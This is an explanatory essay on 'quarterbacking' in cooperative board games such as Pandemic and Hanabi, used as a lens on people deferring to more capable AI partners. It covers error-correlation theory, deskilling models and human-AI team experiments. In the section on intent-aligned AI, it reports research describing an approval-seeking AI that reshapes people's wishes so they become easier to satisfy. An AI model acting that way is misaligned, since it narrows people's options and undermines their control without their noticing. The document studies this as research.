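# The dominant-teammate problem: when a capable AI partner directs joint decisions

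## How one player comes to decide for the whole team

The dominant-teammate problem arises when one member of a team with a shared goal makes the decisions and the others only carry them out. Players of cooperative board games, in which everyone wins or loses together, have argued about it for more than a decade. They call the behaviour quarterbacking, after the American football player who directs the attack, and the person who does it a quarterback or an alpha player. The same problem can arise when a person works with an artificial intelligence (AI) system that is better at their shared task. Board games are easier to analyse because the rules are short and players can see nearly everything that matters.

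Pandemic, which Matt Leacock designed and Z-Man Games published in 2008, is the usual example. Up to four players form a disease-control team and try to find four cures before outbreaks overrun a map of the world. Each turn, a player gets four actions, such as moving a pawn, removing disease cubes, passing a card or curing a disease. Leacock's *Pandemic Rules* (2008) includes a sample turn in which Brian, the Scientist, starts in Manila. He removes a cube there, discards his Manila card to fly to Chennai, takes the Chennai card from Jane, whose pawn is already in the city, and hands in four black cards to cure the black disease. Brian worked out this plan himself after conferring with Jane.

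Two more people join the game, and one of them, Dana, has played thirty times before. She sees the cure before Brian does and tells him which four actions to take, in order. She sends the Medic to Algiers, which has three black cubes and would have an outbreak if it got a fourth, because once the team has the cure, the Medic clears black cubes just by arriving. She tells Jane to build a research station, which Jane's role lets her do without spending a card, and plans her own turn around the others'. Every move is sound and everyone agrees to it. But the other three players have done little except move pawns, and Brian's turn looks the same on the board as it does in the rulebook.

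Dana could play everyone's turn only because several conditions held. The players shared a goal, so nobody had a reason to refuse a good move. They also shared information. Everyone can see the board and the discard piles, and although the standard rules forbid players to show their hands, players may freely tell each other what they hold. The players differed in skill. They also had time to talk, since Pandemic has no clock and its rules encourage open discussion of strategy.

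The designer Justin Gary explains in *Why Cooperation Is Hard to Design* that when everyone wants the same result and sees the same position, there is often a single best move, and a player who can find it has very little reason to defer to anyone else. The size of the problem matters too. Gideon's Gaming's *Board Game Quarterbacking* offers the rule of thumb that a game is prone to quarterbacking if one person could easily play every role alone. For example, if the letters of one Scrabble word were dealt out two to a player, somebody would see the word across all the hands and announce it, rather than the group building it together.

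### Whether the player or the game is at fault

Early work on cooperative games focused on the opposite problem, too little cooperation. In 2006 José Zagal, Jochen Rick and Idris Hsi analysed Reiner Knizia's *Lord of the Rings*, the board game that made the genre a commercial success. They assumed that players arrive with competitive habits and have to unlearn them. They concluded that a collaborative game should create tension between individual advantage and the team's, let players make decisions independently of the team, let them trace results back to those decisions, and give them different abilities so that selfless choices make sense. A quarterback prevents the other players from making independent decisions and tracing the results.

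About a decade later, in a chapter of Brown and MacCallum-Stewart's collection *Rerolling Boardgames*, Zagal reversed the premise and supposed that players now cooperate readily. The designer's task is then to hinder cooperation in interesting ways. Zagal presents this as a thought experiment and admits to having no data for it. In this account, quarterbacking is a failure of trust. The quarterback does not believe that teammates will decide well, and the game becomes a single-player game. This describes an overbearing player better than it describes Dana, who may trust her friends completely and simply see the move first.

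Much of the disagreement over blame comes from this difference. University XP, a site on games and learning, defines quarterbacking as dominating decisions against the other players' consent, which makes it a matter of how players treat each other. In League of Gamemakers' interview *Games of Emotion*, Leacock similarly attributes most of it to mismatched skill or to players who do not know each other well, such as strangers at a convention, and he doubts that design can eliminate it. He also describes a training exercise at the University of Leicester's medical school, where observers coded how students behaved during a game of Pandemic. Groups that received feedback won their next game significantly more often than groups that received none. Players' behavior can evidently change how a team performs under the same rules, but winning more often does not show that the players shared decisions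 more evenly.

The publisher North Star Games, in *Quarterbacking in Coop Games*, blames the rules instead, because quarterbacking gives everybody the best chance to win, and winning is what the players are trying to do. Gideon's Gaming finds both explanations true of different tables and proposes telling them apart by how much effort quarterbacking takes. In a light game, a friendly suggestion can settle someone's whole turn, and a player can avoid making it only by withholding something that would help the team. In Spirit Island, a much heavier game, a would-be quarterback has to study the whole board, ask to see each player's hand and dictate a chain of actions, and by then everyone can see who is causing the trouble. Neither side offers counts of who decided what at real tables, but the friendly case matters most here because one player ends up deciding for the others without anyone behaving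 badly.

The designer Keith Burgun rejects the complaint in *Why "quarterbacking" isn't a problem in cooperative games*. He argues that the real problem is a large gap in skill, which spoils any game. A novice has a terrible time playing chess against a master, but people don't consider that a flaw in chess. He also argues that every known cure makes a game less cooperative, because recognising who has the expertise and letting them act on it is a large part of cooperating. If an appliance breaks and one housemate knows how to fix it, it makes sense for the others to offer help and let that housemate direct the repair. He concedes that many tabletop games are so shallow that the best player's decisions are close to optimal, so the others have nothing to dispute. Deeper games would leave more room for disagreement, but they would also allow larger gaps in skill.

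The chess comparison omits that the losing novice chooses every move and can learn from them, while a novice directed by a quarterback may win without choosing any. The appliance is a better example because nobody in the house wanted the repair for its own sake. Whether the others lose anything by letting the expert direct therefore depends on what they wanted from the activity besides its result. Some players want little besides the result. Gideon's Gaming describes groups that play "by committee", discussing and voting on every pawn's move as if no pawn had an owner, and Gary reports that some people enjoy being told what to do while still feeling that they contributed.

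### What the remedies remove and what they cost

Designers who do want every player to decide have mostly gone after one or another of the conditions that let Dana take over.

Hanabi, by Antoine Bauza, limits the information that players share. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees every hand but their own, and together they try to lay out five coloured series in rising order. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or gives another player a single piece of information, such as which of their cards are fours. The rules ban all other communication, including ordinary conversation. Nobody can direct the table because nobody knows their own cards, and this separation of knowledge later made the game attractive for experiments with AI partners. However, Gary, who loves Hanabi, finds that regular groups begin to pass information through the pace of their speech or a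 sigh at the wrong moment.

Other games give each player a private hand and restrict talk about it. In Shadows over Camelot, players may describe their resources only in general terms, so a player who may not say how many Grail cards they hold can say instead that they feel very well equipped for the Grail quest. In Zagal's experience, groups often ignore the restriction. The Crew, a card game in which teammates must arrange for particular players to win particular cards, has a stricter rule. Once per mission, a player may lay one card face up and mark it as their highest, lowest or only card of that colour. A precise rule is harder to get around than a vague one, but it forces players to stay silent while a teammate makes a mistake they could have prevented. Burgun objects to bans on talking for this reason, and also observes that players find ways to communicate anyway.

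In Space Alert, the crew of a spaceship have limited time to agree on a plan of up to twelve steps, and each player lays face-down cards for their own part in it. When time runs out, the players turn the cards over and find out what they have done. A quarterback has no chance to check the others' cards, so each player stays responsible for their own part. But the plan suffers, because somebody fires a cannon before a colleague has charged it, or forgets a step. Such errors make Space Alert fun, but in most work outside games they would be a reason to slow down.

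In Dead of Winter, a game about surviving among zombies, each player has a secret objective and wins only by meeting both that and the group's objective. One player may also be a traitor. Players therefore have a legitimate reason to ignore good advice, and reason to wonder whose interests the advice serves. Gary considers conflicting goals the only real cure for quarterbacking, because they separate the best move for the group from the best move for the player. But they also replace the warmth of a common cause with suspicion. Zagal points to research from sport and education in which individual goals damaged a group's collaboration and its members' trust in each other. Gary's team considered a traitor rule for the cooperative *Lord of the Rings* card game it was designing, but left it out for the time being.

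None of these rules changes the fact that some players are more skilled than others. Gary thinks giving each player a special power does not help much, since the quarterback still sees all the powers and just has more variables to work with. Leacock noticed that when players roll their own dice, nobody reaches across the table to roll for them, but a sense of ownership over the dice does not improve a weaker player's plan. The remaining option is Burgun's advice to play with people of about one's own level. His complaint about the remedies also largely stands, since each one withholds information, talk, time or loyalty from the team. Designers of procedures for working with AI face the same trade-off when they borrow from these games.

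### An AI in the expert's place

Most of the protections weaken when an AI takes Dana's place. Spirit Island resists quarterbacking because directing four positions at once exhausts a person, but an AI does not tire. A time limit that keeps Dana from planning everyone's turn may still give an AI enough time to do it. Dana also goes home at the end of the evening, while the AI remains available for every decision, including those too small to bother an expert with. Burgun's advice about matched partners has no obvious counterpart either, since few people would choose a weaker AI to keep the game even.

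Two differences make it harder for an AI to take over than for a player in a board game. The AI often lacks information the person has, while players around a board share more of what they know. The person also usually has to ask for the AI's advice and can refuse it. If quarterbacking is defined as directing others without their consent, an AI that answers questions would hardly ever qualify. But Dana's teammates also consented, and Dana still made their decisions for them.

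The AI is also, increasingly often, the better judge. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this for one demanding kind of judgement, deciding which experiments to run on a fixed problem in AI research and what to conclude from them. They recruited 24 people with research experience on the relevant topics, assigned at least two to each of eight tasks, and took the best human attempt on each task as the standard. People and models only described their experiments, and the same coding agent ran them all, so programming skill could not affect the comparison. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on a single high-end graphics processor.

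The measure was a compute multiplier, the computing time the best expert needed to reach a given score divided by the time the model needed. If the expert takes 40 hours and the model 20, the multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A run with the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's run, including salary. Among leading models the multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, so the gap was widening, whereas a novice at Pandemic can hope to catch up with Dana.

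Jaffe and Sherburn compared people with models but did not put them on a team, so their result shows unequal skill but not what a researcher working with such a model would do. It also covers only decisions on tasks that came with a fast, reliable score. When the experimenters withheld the score on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to make the drop statistically significant. The test did not cover choosing which problem to work on. People were still ahead in August 2026 at a related skill, judging research proposals. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, showed models pairs of AI safety proposals and compared their preferences with those of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers and about 50% for chance. A scientist who lets an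 AI choose both the project and the experiments may therefore be following a better judge than themselves on the experiments but a worse one on the project.

### Four things a team can lose

Deference means adopting a partner's judgement in place of one's own. It reduces agency, which is a person's actual influence on what is decided, as distinct from the feeling of it. Gary notes that a player with an elf's special powers still gets to feel like the elf for the night, even when the quarterback makes all the elf's moves. Deference is not a loss in itself, as the housemate with the broken appliance shows, but it can do harm in four ways, and a team may suffer any of them without the others.

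Deferring to a capable AI partner can make decisions worse. Overreliance means deferring when the partner is wrong and one could have known it. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human researchers first measured how much results varied by chance from run to run, and later discarded any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. The model Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. A researcher who knows to check, but skips it because the model does, may base the next month's work on a result that was due to chance.

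When one player decides for the whole team, the others can become deskilled. Deskilling means losing an ability, or failing to gain one, because a machine does the work that would exercise it. North Star Games describes the equivalent among board-game players: people who never get the chance to be wrong don't learn what they could have done differently, so they stay weak, and the quarterback directs the next game too. Brian may win every Tuesday for a year and still be unable to plan a cure when Dana is away.

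The activity can stop being satisfying, even if the team's decisions are excellent. After two enjoyable sessions of the *Lord of the Rings* game, one of Gary's playtesters asked, "What is my presence here actually doing to change the game", compared with having one person run an extra position. The tester's complaint was that the team would have made the same decisions without that player.

Finally, a person can come to make decisions in name only. In Pandemic, the player in the Dispatcher role may move other players' pawns, but only with their permission, according to *Pandemic Rules*. Suppose Dana is the Dispatcher and Jane says yes each time without looking at the board. Dana has followed the rule, and Jane could have stopped any of the moves, but she would not have caught a blunder.

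## What theory says about who should decide

Studying the board before agreeing to Dana's moves helps Jane only if she sometimes sees something Dana has missed and the two can then work out who is right. Researchers have modeled both conditions mathematically, mostly for tasks far simpler than Pandemic.

### Two people who can share only their confidence

In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) asked pairs of people to spot a faint target. Each person saw two displays of six striped patches, one after the other, for 85 milliseconds each. In one display, a single patch, the target, had slightly higher contrast than the rest. Each person privately chose the display they thought contained the target, and if the two disagreed, they talked until they settled on a joint answer. The researchers used many such trials to calculate each person's sensitivity, s, which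 is higher for people who detect small differences in contrast more reliably.

They compared four accounts of what partners can pass on to each other. Partners who exchange only their answers, and settle disagreements as if by flipping a coin, would have a joint sensitivity equal to their average, (s1 + s2)/2. Partners who learn from feedback which of them is more accurate could match that person's sensitivity by following their answers. Partners might also share how confident they feel on each trial. Finally, partners might share what they saw and how reliable their eyesight is as two separate facts.

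If partners with sensitivities s1 and s2 share only their confidence, their joint sensitivity is at best (s1 + s2)/√2. Each person sees the true difference in contrast plus random noise, and sensitivity is higher when the noise is smaller. Confidence is what the person saw divided by the size of their noise. When the partners add their confidences, the total signal is proportional to s1 + s2. The noise partly cancels, so it is only √2 times as large as the noise in one person's confidence.

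If two people have sensitivities of 1 and 1.2, their joint sensitivity is 2.2/√2, or 1.56, which is 30% better than the stronger member alone. If the sensitivities are 1 and 4, the joint sensitivity is 5/√2, or 3.54, so the stronger member would do better alone. The pair does better than its stronger member only if the weaker member's sensitivity is more than √2 − 1 times the stronger member's, or about 41% of it. Someone with a sensitivity of 4 would need a partner with a sensitivity of at least 1.66.

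Ideal pooling, in which each observation counts according to its reliability, gives √(s1² + s2²). This is again 1.56 for the first pair but 4.12 for the second, so even a much weaker partner has something to add. The second pair loses this contribution because a person's confidence reflects both the strength of the evidence and the reliability of their perception. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of two cricket umpires who disagree about whether a bowler overstepped the line. An umpire may feel sure because the foot landed well over the line or because he has sharp eyes, and his colleague cannot tell which. In the pair with sensitivities 1 and 4, the weaker person's confidence contains a quarter as much signal as the stronger person's and just as much random variation, yet both count equally.

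The 2010 experiments fitted this account. Fifteen pairs with similar sensitivities outperformed their better members. In a second experiment, the researchers secretly added visual noise to one partner's display, and the advantage disappeared. Pairs usually did worse than their better member when the weaker partner had less than 40% of the other's sensitivity. Pairs who could talk gained even without learning the correct answers, while pairs who could exchange only their answers gained nothing, even with feedback. Bahrami and colleagues concluded that very unequal partners should rely entirely on the more sensitive one.

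This supports letting Dana decide, but the conclusion depends on how partners communicate. In the 2012 experiment, the loss disappeared when unequal partners marked their confidence on a line on a screen instead of talking. Bang, Fusaroli and colleagues (2014), in *Does interaction matter?*, found that unequal partners who talked did better than they would have by following whoever was more confident. Someone working with an AI also usually knows that it is the stronger partner, unlike the participants whose displays were secretly degraded. Even so, the weaker partner in the second pair could add at most 3%.

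### When a less accurate person can still catch errors

Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions correctly 95% of the time and a person 80%, and their errors are independent, so the person is still right 80% of the time on questions the AI gets wrong. Out of 100 questions, both are right on 76, only the AI on 19 and only the person on 4, and both are wrong on 1. They disagree on 23 questions, and the AI is right on 19 of those. Someone with nothing else to go on should follow the AI every time and will get 95 right. Someone who could recognise the 4 questions where only the person is right would get 99.

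As the person's skill falls, there are fewer AI errors to catch and many more false alarms to sort through.

| Person's accuracy | Disagreements per 100 questions | AI errors among them | Disagreements per AI error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 14 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 80% | 23 | 4 | 6 |
| 70% | 32 | 3.5 | 9 |
| 60% | 41 | 3 | 14 |
| 50% | 50 | 2.5 | 20 |

A person with 50% accuracy is guessing. The AI is then wrong in one disagreement in 20, which is also its error rate across all questions, so rechecking questions at random would work just as well as rechecking the disagreements.

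When a person's errors are correlated with the AI's, the person can catch fewer of the AI's errors. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) gives the chance that the person and the AI are both wrong as e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)), where e₁ and e₂ are their error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the AI is 95% accurate and the person 80%, a correlation of 0.2 reduces the number of AI errors the person could catch in 100 decisions from 4 to 2.3. A correlation of 0.4 reduces it to 0.5, and at about 0.46 the person is wrong every time the AI is.

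Guo and colleagues also prove that, beyond a certain correlation, no rule that uses only the two answers and the stated confidence can achieve complementarity, where the person and the AI together do better than either alone. Their simple formula for that limit holds only when both parties are close to guessing, so it does not apply to this pair. The proof also does not cover discussions that produce an answer neither partner had before. It does help explain why, as they note, a meta-analysis found that combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

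Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, measured how independent people and machines are on a real task. They had 145 people and five image-recognition networks sort 4,800 distorted pictures into categories such as bear, boat and oven, then combined the answers statistically, two judges at a time. Confidence scores correlated at about 0.4 between a person and a network, compared with about 0.7 between two people or two networks. Because of this lower correlation, a person paired with a network could do better than two networks, even when both networks were more accurate than the person. The formula above requires correlations between errors, so these correlations between confidence scores cannot be used in it.

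That worked only when the gap in accuracy between the person and the network was fairly small. The researchers calculated that the gap would still have a limit even if the correlation were zero. They concluded that AI advice should be as independent as possible of the person's judgement. The networks are now old, but *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) reports a similar result for language models. People improved teams with more accurate machines when confidence tracked accuracy and the people and machines made different mistakes.

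Someone still has to work out which disagreements are the exceptions. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, studied calibrated forecasters, meaning that events they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time. They proved that any fixed rule for combining such forecasts into a yes or no will sometimes do worse than the least accurate forecaster, unless it practically always follows the same forecaster. This happens because neither partner can tell from their own record how often they are right when they disagree, which depends on how their errors overlap. In the counts above, the AI is right on 95% of all questions but only 83% of disagreements, and the person is right on 80% of all questions but only 17% of disagreements.

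The theorem allows one exception, which is that a calibrated forecaster who is completely certain can safely overrule the other. One partner could therefore decide, while the other steps in only to correct obvious mistakes. To do better, the partners need independent judgements or a record of how both have performed on the same questions.

An AI that signals its doubts makes the person's task easier. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), people should rely on their own judgement when the AI's confidence is so low that they are more likely to be right. Suppose the AI marks 10 of its 100 answers as doubtful, and 4 of its 5 errors are among them. If a person answers those 10 questions instead and gets 8 right, the joint score rises from 95 to 97. If the person gets only 6 right, the score stays at 95, and with fewer than 6 it falls.

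### How sensible deference can remove the check

A person who wants good results therefore has reason both to follow the AI on most questions and to stay skilled enough to handle the doubtful ones. These aims conflict if the AI is more likely to be right each time, the person cannot tell when it is wrong, and noticing errors takes practice that the person gets neither from accepting answers nor from anything else in their life. In that case, each act of deference is right given what the person knows at the time, but repeated deference leaves them unable to catch errors they could once have caught. *AI as Teammate* (2026) makes this argument about doctors in training, whose acts of delegation may each be reasonable and efficient but together erode the skill being delegated.

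The process also reinforces itself. When a person's accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the AI's share of correct answers in their disagreements rises from 83% to 93%, which gives the person more reason to defer.

Losing the skill doesn't affect results at first, because a person who always follows the AI gets 95 questions right whether their own accuracy is 80% or 50%. It matters when the person needs the skill, perhaps because the AI has marked an answer as doubtful, handles that kind of question badly, or is unavailable. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that people may remain able to delegate a task but lose the ability to judge the result. The AI would then in effect be making the decision, even if a person still had to approve it.

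Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, modelled this process for a learner who faces many similar tasks and delegates some of them. Skill ranges from 0 to 1, rising with independent work and decaying with delegation. If the learner always delegates the same share of tasks, skill settles at a fixed level. At the decay rate in the paper's main illustrations, someone who always delegates half the tasks ends up with a third of full skill.

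If the learner instead delegates more whenever the AI's results are better, there are two stable outcomes, full skill with no delegation and no skill with complete delegation. A small difference at the start can determine which one the learner reaches. The tipping point is delegating a third of the tasks when the learner and the AI both have skill 0.5, and a ninth when both have skill 0.8, so a better AI makes the low-skill outcome harder to avoid.

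Huang and Vishnoi also prove that the learner's results eventually fall below what they would have been without AI. But this depends on their assumption that a person practising alone keeps improving towards perfection and so overtakes any imperfect AI. If nobody can overtake the AI, the learner still loses skill, but the results need not be worse than without AI.

Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, show more precisely when results suffer. In their model, a worker's skill settles at a level proportional to the share of work done without AI. The following example uses the settings from one of their illustrations. A worker produces 1 unit at full skill, and the AI helps novices and experts equally. If the AI's own contribution rates 1 on the same scale, the worker uses it for an eighth of the work, and output first rises to 1.11. Skill then declines to 0.875, and output settles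 at 0.98, slightly below where it started. A worker who foresaw this would still adopt the AI, because the gains come before the losses. If the AI is rated 1.5, skill falls to 0.625, but output settles at 1.05, so it stays above its starting level despite the permanent loss of skill.

Judged by results, the argument therefore fails when the AI is good enough to make up for the lost skill or when people no longer need it. *Brainrot* (2026) gives the example of the calculator, which does little or no harm to adults who already know arithmetic. Few of them would catch a calculator's mistake by doing long division, and calculators rarely make mistakes.

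Other premises can fail too. In the model from *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), AI assistance does not reduce productivity if skill hardly decays. People may also practise elsewhere or learn by studying the AI's answers, although Huang and Vishnoi found that a low-skill outcome remained possible when they added such learning to their model. And someone whose errors closely match the AI's would catch few of its mistakes even before losing any skill. None of the models establishes how fast real skills fade, so experiments are needed to measure it.

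### What players lose when the team wins

Brian could object to Dana's directions even if the team won every Tuesday, so better results, now or later, may not be the only reason to keep a person deciding. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as voluntarily trying to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Golfers want the ball in the hole, but they don't carry it there by hand. Hurka's *How Much Are Games Like Art?* (2022) explains that the goal is one people could understand and achieve outside the game. *Agency as Art*, a set of reading notes by Moontower Meta, describes how Suits contrasted games with "technical activity", in which people value the end itself and so pursue it as efficiently as they can.

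Building on Suits, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Games and the Art of Agency* that a game's rules and goals specify a form of agency for the player to adopt. In what he calls striving play, people try to win for the sake of the struggle. In an interview for the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2023), Nguyen cites "stupid games" as proof that people can play this way. In Twister, for example, the fun lies in falling over, but only if the players are really trying to stay up. In University of Utah Magazine's *The Science and Art of Play*, he observes that marathon runners who only wanted to reach the finish would take the shortest route.

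Hurka argues that the main value of games is achievement, which is greater when the game is harder. Nguyen replies in *Defending Games* that achievement alone cannot explain the variety of ways people play, and that aesthetic value matters at least as much. Brian loses out on either view, because Dana did the struggling and the achievement is largely hers.

Most uses of AI are closer to technical activity. A patient wants the right diagnosis, and a doctor who chose a less reliable method because it was more absorbing would be treating the patient badly. Some work, however, is valued both for its result and for the doing of it. A scientist may want a disease cured and also want to be the one who works out how. Accurate advice from an AI can help cure the disease while keeping the scientist from working it out.

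### Whether serving people's intentions protects them

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that it would not be enough for an AI to ask people what they want from an activity and act accordingly, because the AI can also change what they want. They use "agency" to mean the worthwhile options that people will have in future and be able to achieve, which is broader than a person's influence on a decision. An AI that seeks people's approval can succeed by solving their problems or by making their wishes simpler and more predictable. Changing their wishes in this way may become easier as AI systems grow more capable. People might not object, since they can feel in control when they are not.

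They illustrate this with a simulated person who repeatedly chooses among four options with the same average reward. When only random influences change how much the person values each option, all four stay in use over 10,000 choices. The researchers then add an AI that recommends whichever option it expects the person to value most. Each recommendation also raises that option's value to the person by 1/200 the size of the random influences. Over time one option crowds out the others, although the AI is truthful and has no aims of its own. When the researchers limit how far the AI can shift the values, the other options survive better.

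The simulation shows what would happen if recommendations changed what people value, but it assumes this influence rather than testing for it in real people. The simulated person collects more reward with the AI than without it, so the outcome is a loss only to someone who values options apart from the rewards they bring. Mitelut and colleagues do, and they propose that AI systems treat the loss of options as a separate harm, possibly one that no economic gain could outweigh. Empowerment, a measure of how much a person's own actions can change what happens next, is a related idea that programmers can use.

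Mitelut and colleagues expect that AI systems will increasingly have to judge which actions preserve human agency, because people will not be able to foresee the consequences. But under their remedy, the AI would also decide which options are worth keeping, and people might reasonably want to make that decision themselves.

### The case for delegating

People often give up options and are glad they did. Mitelut and colleagues acknowledge this objection to their own view, noting that people accept limits on their freedom so that they can live among many others. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* asks why, legal and ethical considerations aside, a person should take part in a decision at all when the AI is more accurate. Delegation can also free people for work that matters more to them. According to *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled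 Systems* (2026), it can leave decision-makers with more capacity for judgement in difficult situations, though with a narrow loss of skill in whatever they routinely hand over first. On this view, someone who chooses what to delegate still exercises agency, as does the housemate with the broken appliance who lets somebody else direct the repair.

This defence is convincing as long as people can tell whether the arrangement still serves them and can end it if it doesn't. Both become harder as their skills decline. Mitelut and colleagues add that somebody would have to decide on everyone's behalf how much agency to give up, and they doubt that giving up nearly all of it could be safe while the technology keeps developing.

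Who makes the choice also matters. In Caosun and Aral's model, a worker may knowingly accept lower skill later in return for higher output now. But a manager with a shorter time horizon will use more AI than the worker would choose, and can leave the worker worse off than if the firm had never adopted it. Caosun and Aral call this the augmentation trap. Brian can reasonably let Dana run the game on Tuesdays, since he makes the choice and bears the consequences. But if his employer chooses to have an AI make the decisions in his job, he still arrives at his next job without the skill.

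## Experiments in which people and AI share a game or task

The theory so far treats a joint decision as two answers to one question. In most shared work, partners also have to act at the same time, predict each other's next step and stay out of each other's way. A partner with better solo performance may still make this coordination harder.

### A stronger player that slowed its team

Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski (2025), in *Super Mario Meets AI*, based their experiment on Dash and Dine, a cooking game in Super Mario Party for the Nintendo Switch. In each one-minute round, players steer characters to collect the ingredients for a recipe. The game has built-in AI players, so the researchers could replace a human player with an AI one without changing the task.

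Participants first played four rounds alone. Kogut told Harvard Business Review in 2024 that people collected an average of 6.4 ingredients per round and the AI 7.5, and that only 3% of people outperformed the AI. The researchers then formed 110 teams of two. Two teams played at a time, with all four characters on one television screen, so players had to avoid colliding with the other team as well as with their partner. After six of the twelve rounds, an AI replaced one member of some teams.

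If partners collected as much together as they did alone, two average people would gather 12.8 ingredients per round, and an average person with the AI would gather 13.9, about 9% more. Instead, in the first round after the change, teams with an AI gathered 8% fewer than teams that had kept both members. The gap halved over the next four rounds and disappeared in the last, when teams with an AI only matched the all-human teams despite the AI's extra skill. Over all six rounds, teams with an AI gathered about three fewer ingredients, or roughly 4%.

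Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that players coordinated less well, trusted their team less and put in less effort. Columbia Business School adds that people became worse at anticipating one another and bumped into teammates more often. Kogut also argues that teams became less sociable with an AI, which lowered people's motivation. Of those surveyed, 84% preferred a human partner, even though the whole team earned a bonus when it did well. The quick recovery fits the coordination explanation better, because six minutes may be long enough to learn how a computer-controlled character moves, but participants were more suspicious of the AI after playing with it than before.

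An earlier summary of *Super Mario Meets AI* explains that the researchers also added new human players to some teams at random, because any new partner can disrupt a team. When Harvard Business Review asked Kogut how he could rule out this ordinary disruption, he pointed to neighbouring all-human teams that shared a screen with an AI. They also gathered less in the first round after the change, and accounted for as much of the total loss as the teams the AI had joined. According to Kogut, only an AI newcomer disrupted the neighbours. Dell'Acqua gives ordinary disruption more weight. In Dropbox's *What happens when AI joins your team?* (2025), he observes that a new human teammate also causes some disruption, and suggests that teams might eventually score higher with the AI than without it, though six rounds were too few to find out.

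The weaker a team's human players were, the more its total fell after an AI joined. Teams of highly skilled players gathered slightly more with the AI, perhaps because they had routines that a new partner could fit into. Kogut therefore advises companies to introduce AI partners to their most skilled workers first, although these workers need a strong partner least.

The AI never told anyone what to do and people chose all of their own moves, so the experiment did not reproduce quarterbacking. The team still did worse because a partner had become hard to predict. In *Who/What Is My Teammate?*, McNeese, Schelble and colleagues (2021) used a different task and found that mixed teams of people and AI outscored all-human teams, and all-AI teams scored highest. However, members of mixed teams rated their team cognition, roughly how well a team shares an understanding of its task, 58% lower than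 members of all-human teams did. A strong AI partner can therefore raise or lower a team's score depending on the task, but in both experiments people felt less like a team.

When teams recover, the people usually do the adapting. *Understanding the Criticality of Human Adaptation when Designing Human-Centered AI Teammates* observed 60 participants and found that they actively adapted to their AI teammates, even when those teammates changed. Flathmann and McNeese regard this as a human strength that designers should use. But if only the people adapt, the AI's way of playing ends up determining how the team works, without anyone giving or agreeing to an order.

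### High scores with an unpopular partner

In the card game Hanabi, players see every hand but their own and can influence each other only through a limited supply of hints. Researchers can therefore use the game to study whether partners understand each other. A perfect score is 25 points.

Many AI agents learn Hanabi by playing with copies of themselves, and can develop conventions that other players don't understand. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), one such agent averaged 24 points with a copy of itself but only 9.15 with people. The researchers trained another agent, Other-Play, to cooperate with unfamiliar partners, and it averaged 15.75 with people.

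In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) compared Other-Play with SmartBot, an agent that follows hand-written rules. They expected Other-Play to score higher and people to prefer it. Twenty-nine adults played three games with each agent without knowing which was which, and rated their partner after every game.

Scores with SmartBot and Other-Play did not differ significantly, but people strongly favoured SmartBot. They preferred playing with it, trusted it more, found it more reliable, felt a better mutual understanding with it, and judged it the better Hanabi player. Three participants came within a point of a perfect score with Other-Play. Over three games, they totalled 57, 68 and 70 points with Other-Play, compared with 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot. All three still gave SmartBot the strongest preference the questionnaire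 allowed.

Players' comments suggest that they had lost influence over their partner. After Other-Play ignored several hints, one player complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away". Neither Other-Play nor SmartBot could give orders, but a player whose hints have no effect has little say in what the partner does. Some players became so frustrated that they stopped trying to work as a team, and then reported a low mental workload. A researcher who saw only the workload ratings might have read them as a sign of smooth cooperation.

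The 19 participants who considered themselves experienced rated Other-Play much more harshly than the 10 novices did, but the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts decide by recognising familiar situations, which they cannot do with an unpredictable partner. In Dash and Dine, by contrast, the most skilled players coped best with an AI. The results may differ because much of a Hanabi expert's skill is interpreting a partner's hints, which is of little use when the partner uses hints differently.

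MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where most of the researchers worked, reported that strange or seemingly illogical moves most damaged players' trust. One participant called SmartBot "dumb but workable". Ross Allen, one of the researchers, predicted that people would trust an agent more if it could explain its odd moves afterwards, even if its decisions stayed the same. That would help when the odd moves were good, but a convincing explanation could also lead people to trust a mistake.

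The agents in that study are now old, and newer ones have produced different results. For *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), Siu, Peña and colleagues had 241 people each play four games with each of two agents, from a set of eight. The first game with each agent did not count. Participants then rated each agent's teamwork from 0 to 35, based on questions such as whether the agent understood their intentions. Several agents trained by off-belief learning received some of the highest ratings, so people evidently did not object to learned agents as such. The most basic of these agents plays only on the facts of the game, without guessing at its partner's habits, and the others build on it.

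Players in the larger experiment rated Other-Play and SmartBot similarly, so the strong preference found in 2021 did not clearly reappear. A less experienced group may explain the change, since most of the 2021 players were experienced and the novices among them rated the two agents alike.

The team's score was again a weak predictor of how people rated their partner. With an agent that moved at random excluded, the correlation between score and teamwork rating was 0.20, so score accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings. The variety of an agent's moves predicted ratings somewhat better, with a correlation of 0.30.

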